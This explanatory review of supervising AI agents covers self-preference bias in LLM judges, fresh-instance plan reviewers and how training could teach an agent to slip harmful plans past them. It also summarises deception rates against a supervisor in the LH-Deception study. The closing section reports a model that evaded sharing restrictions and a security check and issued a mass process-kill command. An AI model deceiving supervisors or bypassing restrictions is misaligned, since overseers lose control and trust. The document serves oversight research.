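Most recent measurements address the narrower question of whether a model overrates its own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge may give its own answers higher scores because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures how far those scores exceed a reference judgement of the answers' quality.

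*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges of medical answers with a panel of other models. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Related models may not be independent either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found signs that judges built on Qwen favoured one another.

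Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models rate sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list, so writing style could not reveal the source. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own sets. When the researchers added labels, the judges raised their scores for anything labelled as their own, even if the label was false. One possible explanation for both results is that judges like their own style of writing or reasoning, and stop favouring themselves once a test removes it.

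*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to supervision. On four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, models more often failed to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling the monitor that the action came from the same model was not enough to produce the effect. The result supports having a fresh instance of the model do the review. The bias probably doesn't explain Seymour Cash's approvals, because Claudius's requests reached Cash as messages from another agent.

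Favouring its own model's output may not have been the manager's main fault. It seems to have given in to the same hard-luck stories as Claudius, and a judge with no self-preference could do that too. None of these studies tested whether two agents on the same model are persuaded by the same plea. A shared model doesn't rule out useful supervision. In Dahal and colleagues' experiments, Gemini was good at judging proofs that other Gemini calls had written, but a careful reader can find gaps in a proof, whereas a customer's story may have none.

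Replaying the shop's logged requests would be an easy way to test Anthropic's explanation. Another company's model could decide each request using Seymour Cash's prompt, and people could mark which ones a sensible shopkeeper would have granted. If the other model approved far fewer bad deals without refusing more good ones, the shared model would be the likely cause of Seymour Cash's leniency. If it was just as lenient, the more likely cause would be the training to be helpful that most chat models receive, and switching to another company's model would not make the manager stricter.

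## Separate model instances as reviewers of an agent's plans

Project Vend's manager and shopkeeper shared a chat channel, and their views converged as they talked. A reviewer that has never seen the conversation can't be drawn into agreement by it. Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed that agents use such reviewers. Before the agent acts, the harness sends its plan to fresh instances of a language model, with scripted prompts to criticize it. Some instances assess whether the plan will work, and others assess whether it is safe and whether it fits the goals that people gave the agent, which is roughly what researchers mean by alignment.

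A fresh instance is a new call to the model, without the history of the run. Herd compares it to a newcomer who reviews a committee's plan without having attended its meetings. The fresh instance doesn't see the discussion that led to the plan, so that discussion can't mislead it, though a slanted description or a planted instruction in the plan still can. If the harness instead asks the worker whether to go ahead, the worker will usually say yes, because its input already contains all its reasons for the plan. Khullar and colleagues found that models more often overlook a risky action when it appears as their own earlier turn, which supports this part of the proposal.

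The reviewer also needs written goals to check the plan against. In Herd's example, the agent has instructions to make the user a lot of money, make the world a better place, and check with the user before doing anything that might escape the user's control, cost more than a set amount or endanger anyone. The last instruction is by far the easiest to check a plan against.

### Why developers might want it anyway

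Safety measures often go unused because they make a product slower or less capable, a penalty known as the "alignment tax". Herd predicts a low alignment tax for plan review because developers who want an agent to finish its jobs already have reason to check its plans for mistakes. Once that check exists, adding a question about safety takes only one or two more model calls.

The harness can also match the amount of review to the stakes. Renaming a file might need no review, while a large payment might justify a dozen reviewer calls and a person's approval. This applies the rule for valuing computations. However, some component has to estimate the stakes, and if the worker does it, it may underrate a dangerous step. A fixed list of actions that always trigger review, such as payments and deletions, would be cruder but safer.

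Herd acknowledges, however, that developers will want to cut back a review process that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans. They may have good reason to, because Vasudev and colleagues' critic often interrupted runs that were going well.

### System 2 alignment: reviewing goals and memory too

Herd later extended the proposal into what he calls System 2 alignment, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Review now covers changes to the agent's goals and memory as well as its actions. For example, an agent might decide that "person" includes anything sentient. If it stores that conclusion, every rule about persons changes its meaning, although nobody has edited the rules. An agent might also adopt a subgoal of hiding its plan from the user. A reviewer that checked only actions would miss both changes until they affected what the agent did.

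Deliberation, one of two methods used alongside review, means comparing several lines of thought before settling on one. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", announced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. In OpenAI's example, a user hides a forbidden request in a cipher, and the model works through it and concludes that the policy rules out an answer.

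Thought management means deciding what is worth thinking about, which is what MetaCtrl's controller and Magentic-One's progress ledger are used for. Herd argues that people get through long projects by catching their mistakes rather than avoiding them. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of five subtasks, it completes all five only 59% of the time. If it noticed half of its failures and retried each of those once, with the same 90% chance, it would complete all five about 75% of the time.

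Developers want all three abilities for ordinary performance, so Herd expects them to exist even if no one is worried about safety. He says he doesn't know whether they would be enough to keep a very capable agent pursuing its intended goals.

### One plan from draft to approval

Suppose a small museum asks an agent to halve its online storage bill. The agent plans to delete every file nobody has opened in two years and to cancel the backup service.

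1. The harness sends the request and the plan to three fresh instances. One judges that the plan would halve the bill. Another, asked how the plan could fail, points out that staff may need old insurance records. The third, asked for the worst side effect, answers that the museum could lose its only scans of fragile documents.
2. The harness asks three more instances how likely that loss is. They answer 10%, 20% and 30%, an average of 20%. The harness rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of permanent loss, so it returns the plan to the worker with the objections.
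3. The worker revises the plan. It will move old files to cheaper archive storage, delete only exact duplicates and keep the backup.
4. New instances, which have not seen the first version, put the risk of permanent loss at 1%, 2% and 3%. The harness approves the plan. If the risk had still been too high, it could have asked the museum to decide.
5. After the move, the worker tries to store a note that the museum doesn't need files older than two years. A reviewer finds no such statement in the request, so the harness stores only the date of the move and the new location.

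The sequence of prompts, averaging and thresholds follows Herd's sketch, and the review of the note follows his later extension. The percentages are guesses, because the reviewers can't check whether the museum has other copies of the scans. A program that searched for copies would give better evidence than any number of reviewers. Averaging can also hide a useful warning. Estimates of 0%, 0% and 12% average 4%, so the plan would pass even if one reviewer had noticed a real danger. Using the highest estimate would stop the plan, but would also reject more harmless ones.

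### Training the agent to get past its reviewer

Herd argues that the review can be trusted, assuming nobody trains the agent further by reinforcement learning. Without such training, nothing directly pushes the agent to deceive its reviewers. When a commenter asked whether the reviewer's verdict would serve as a training signal, Herd replied that it would only be used to decide whether an action goes ahead. He hoped developers would not train the agent's whole control loop by reinforcement learning, because that would bring back the problem of optimising a goal that nobody has carefully defined. The commenter hoped so too, but thought developers would do it anyway because it would make agents more capable.

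An agent can learn to get harmful plans past a reviewer without intending to deceive it. Suppose the agent writes 100 harmful plans during training and the reviewer blocks 90 of them. The other ten earn a reward if they complete the task. Training then makes the agent more likely to write plans like those ten, with whatever feature got them past the reviewer, perhaps a vague description of the risky step. The reviewer would block fewer and fewer plans, and developers could mistakenly conclude that the agent had become safer.

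The commenter also raised the option of fixing the agent's weights after training and adding the reviewer only at deployment, so that the reviewer's verdicts never affect the agent's training. This is sensible, and the researchers who built the introspective observer similarly advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports. But an agent that has learned to work around obstacles in general may still try to work around a veto. Herd's later work leaves open whether developers will script the reviewing or train it into the model. If they train it in by reinforcement learning, the condition he relied on in 2023 no longer holds.

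### Shared faults and unfaithful plans

Reviewers that run on the worker's model may share its blind spots, and Anthropic suspected this of its shop manager. Herd accepts that models have dramatic blind spots and suggests remedies including different models, prompts that approach the plan from different angles, and outside tools. He argues that a harmful instance would have to outsmart a system of other instances. That argument is much weaker if those instances all run the same model and the plan exploits a mistake they all make.

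Another commenter objected that a powerful model may have intuitions that it can't express in language, so a review in language would miss any bad tendencies in those intuitions. The commenter also expected agents that skip reviews to outcompete agents that spend resources on them. Herd largely agreed, but replied that most of these problems affect any advanced AI that people are likely to build soon, and that agents that work in language are at least easier to inspect. He would make accepting human correction the agent's highest goal, so that people could fix what the reviewers missed. These arguments support review over the alternatives, but fall well short of showing that it is safe. Herd himself doesn't consider it reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised.

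The agent may also depart from the plan the reviewer approved, partly because written reasoning can omit what actually drives a model's choices. Herd suggests giving each instance a smaller piece of the problem, which leaves less room for unseen reasoning. He later added that a fresh copy of the same model might read shorthand that people can't, though heavy training could push the useful reasoning into the hidden states, where no reader of the text would find it.

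An agent can also submit an honest plan, then depart from it when it runs into an obstacle. In the museum example, the harness could prevent this by allowing only the approved moves and deletions. On an open-ended job, nobody can list the permitted actions in advance, so something has to watch the agent as it works.

### LH-Deception: fourteen tasks under one supervisor

Herd's proposal did not include an experiment. The closest test of a supervisor that follows a worker through a long job is the simulation in *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A model called the performer advises an invented start-up on 14 linked tasks, from market research to a launch plan. About half of the tasks include a complication, such as missing survey data or an investor who threatens to withdraw, at one of four levels of pressure.

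The supervisor, GPT-5-mini, reads each attempt, gives feedback and either accepts the work or asks for another try, up to three attempts per task. It keeps the last seven exchanges word for word and summaries of older ones. After every attempt, it also updates scores for its trust in the performer's honesty, its satisfaction with the work and how comfortable the collaboration feels. Each score starts at zero and can range from −1 to 1. The supervisor accepts the work once satisfaction reaches 0.2.

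After all 14 tasks, a separate auditor, GPT-5, reads the full record and marks each attempt as deceptive or not. It counts invented facts, hidden problems and deliberate vagueness as deception, but only with a plausible intent to mislead. Xu and colleagues ran 11 models 20 times each, and the table shows seven of the models.

| Performer | Attempts marked deceptive | Average trust | Average satisfaction |
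|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79.3% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

In general, models that deceived more earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.8 across the 11 model averages. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust. Some of that correlation comes from the study's design, because the supervisor and the auditor have similar instructions about what counts as deception. The supervisor may also trust a model less when its work is poor, and weaker performers needed more attempts and deceived more often.

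The exceptions matter more for using a trust score as a monitor. The auditor marked over three quarters of gpt-oss-120b's attempts as deceptive, yet the supervisor gave it about the same trust score as DeepSeek V3.1, which deceived less than half as often. The supervisor's average satisfaction with gpt-oss-120b was also above the level for accepting work. A controller that stepped in only when trust was low would have treated gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1 alike, and would have rated o3 as more trustworthy than Claude Sonnet 4.

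The deception rates call for some caution. Three people labelled 155 attempts, and their agreement with the auditor had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is good, but the auditor has to infer intent from text, and it counts some careless citation as deception. The rates also depend on the job. When Xu and colleagues had three of the models plan a student programming event instead, the models ranked in the same order, but their rates rose by 21 to 25 percentage points.

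The supervisor's feedback didn't always work. The supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the earlier round whenever it cited an old document. Two tasks later, Gemini wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" but cited an old document without identifying the round. The experiment can't show whether supervision reduced deception overall, because every performer had a supervisor. The performers also had no tools, so they could misreport their work but couldn't take a harmful action.

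An auditor that saw only the single step after each complication marked fewer attempts as deceptive than one that saw the full record. The gap averaged 7.1 points across four models and was 12.6 points for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues attribute it to omissions and misstatements that appear several turns later. Some of the extra cases marked by the auditor with the full record could be false alarms, since the human check covered only that auditor. Even so, a reviewer that knows nothing of the run can't notice when a figure contradicts an earlier one, though it is harder to influence.

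### OpenAI's monitor for sequences of actions

The same trade-off appeared in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying where earlier models usually gave up, and it sometimes found a way round. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it spent about an hour looking for a way past the restrictions, then followed a public project's instructions instead and posted the results there. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check that had blocked a step.

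Many of OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, but OpenAI found that a sequence of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. A fresh reviewer that saw only the next step would have the same weakness. In the security check case, the model openly stated its purpose in its comments and reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole run would have had clear evidence of it.

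OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. Agents can also forget instructions when harnesses summarise their history. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can resume it after a false alarm. A mistaken pause leaves the work intact, unlike Vasudev and colleagues' rollback, though a job that runs overnight may sit idle until morning.

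To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged everything they missed to be low severity, but it gives no figures. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. One of the low-severity misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. A stricter grader might have rated the attempt by the damage it would have done.

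OpenAI then restored limited access, and at the time of publication it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use. It had also retrained the model, so that record can't be credited to the monitor alone. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. It has not published how many of the pauses were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much less cautious the monitor has become.
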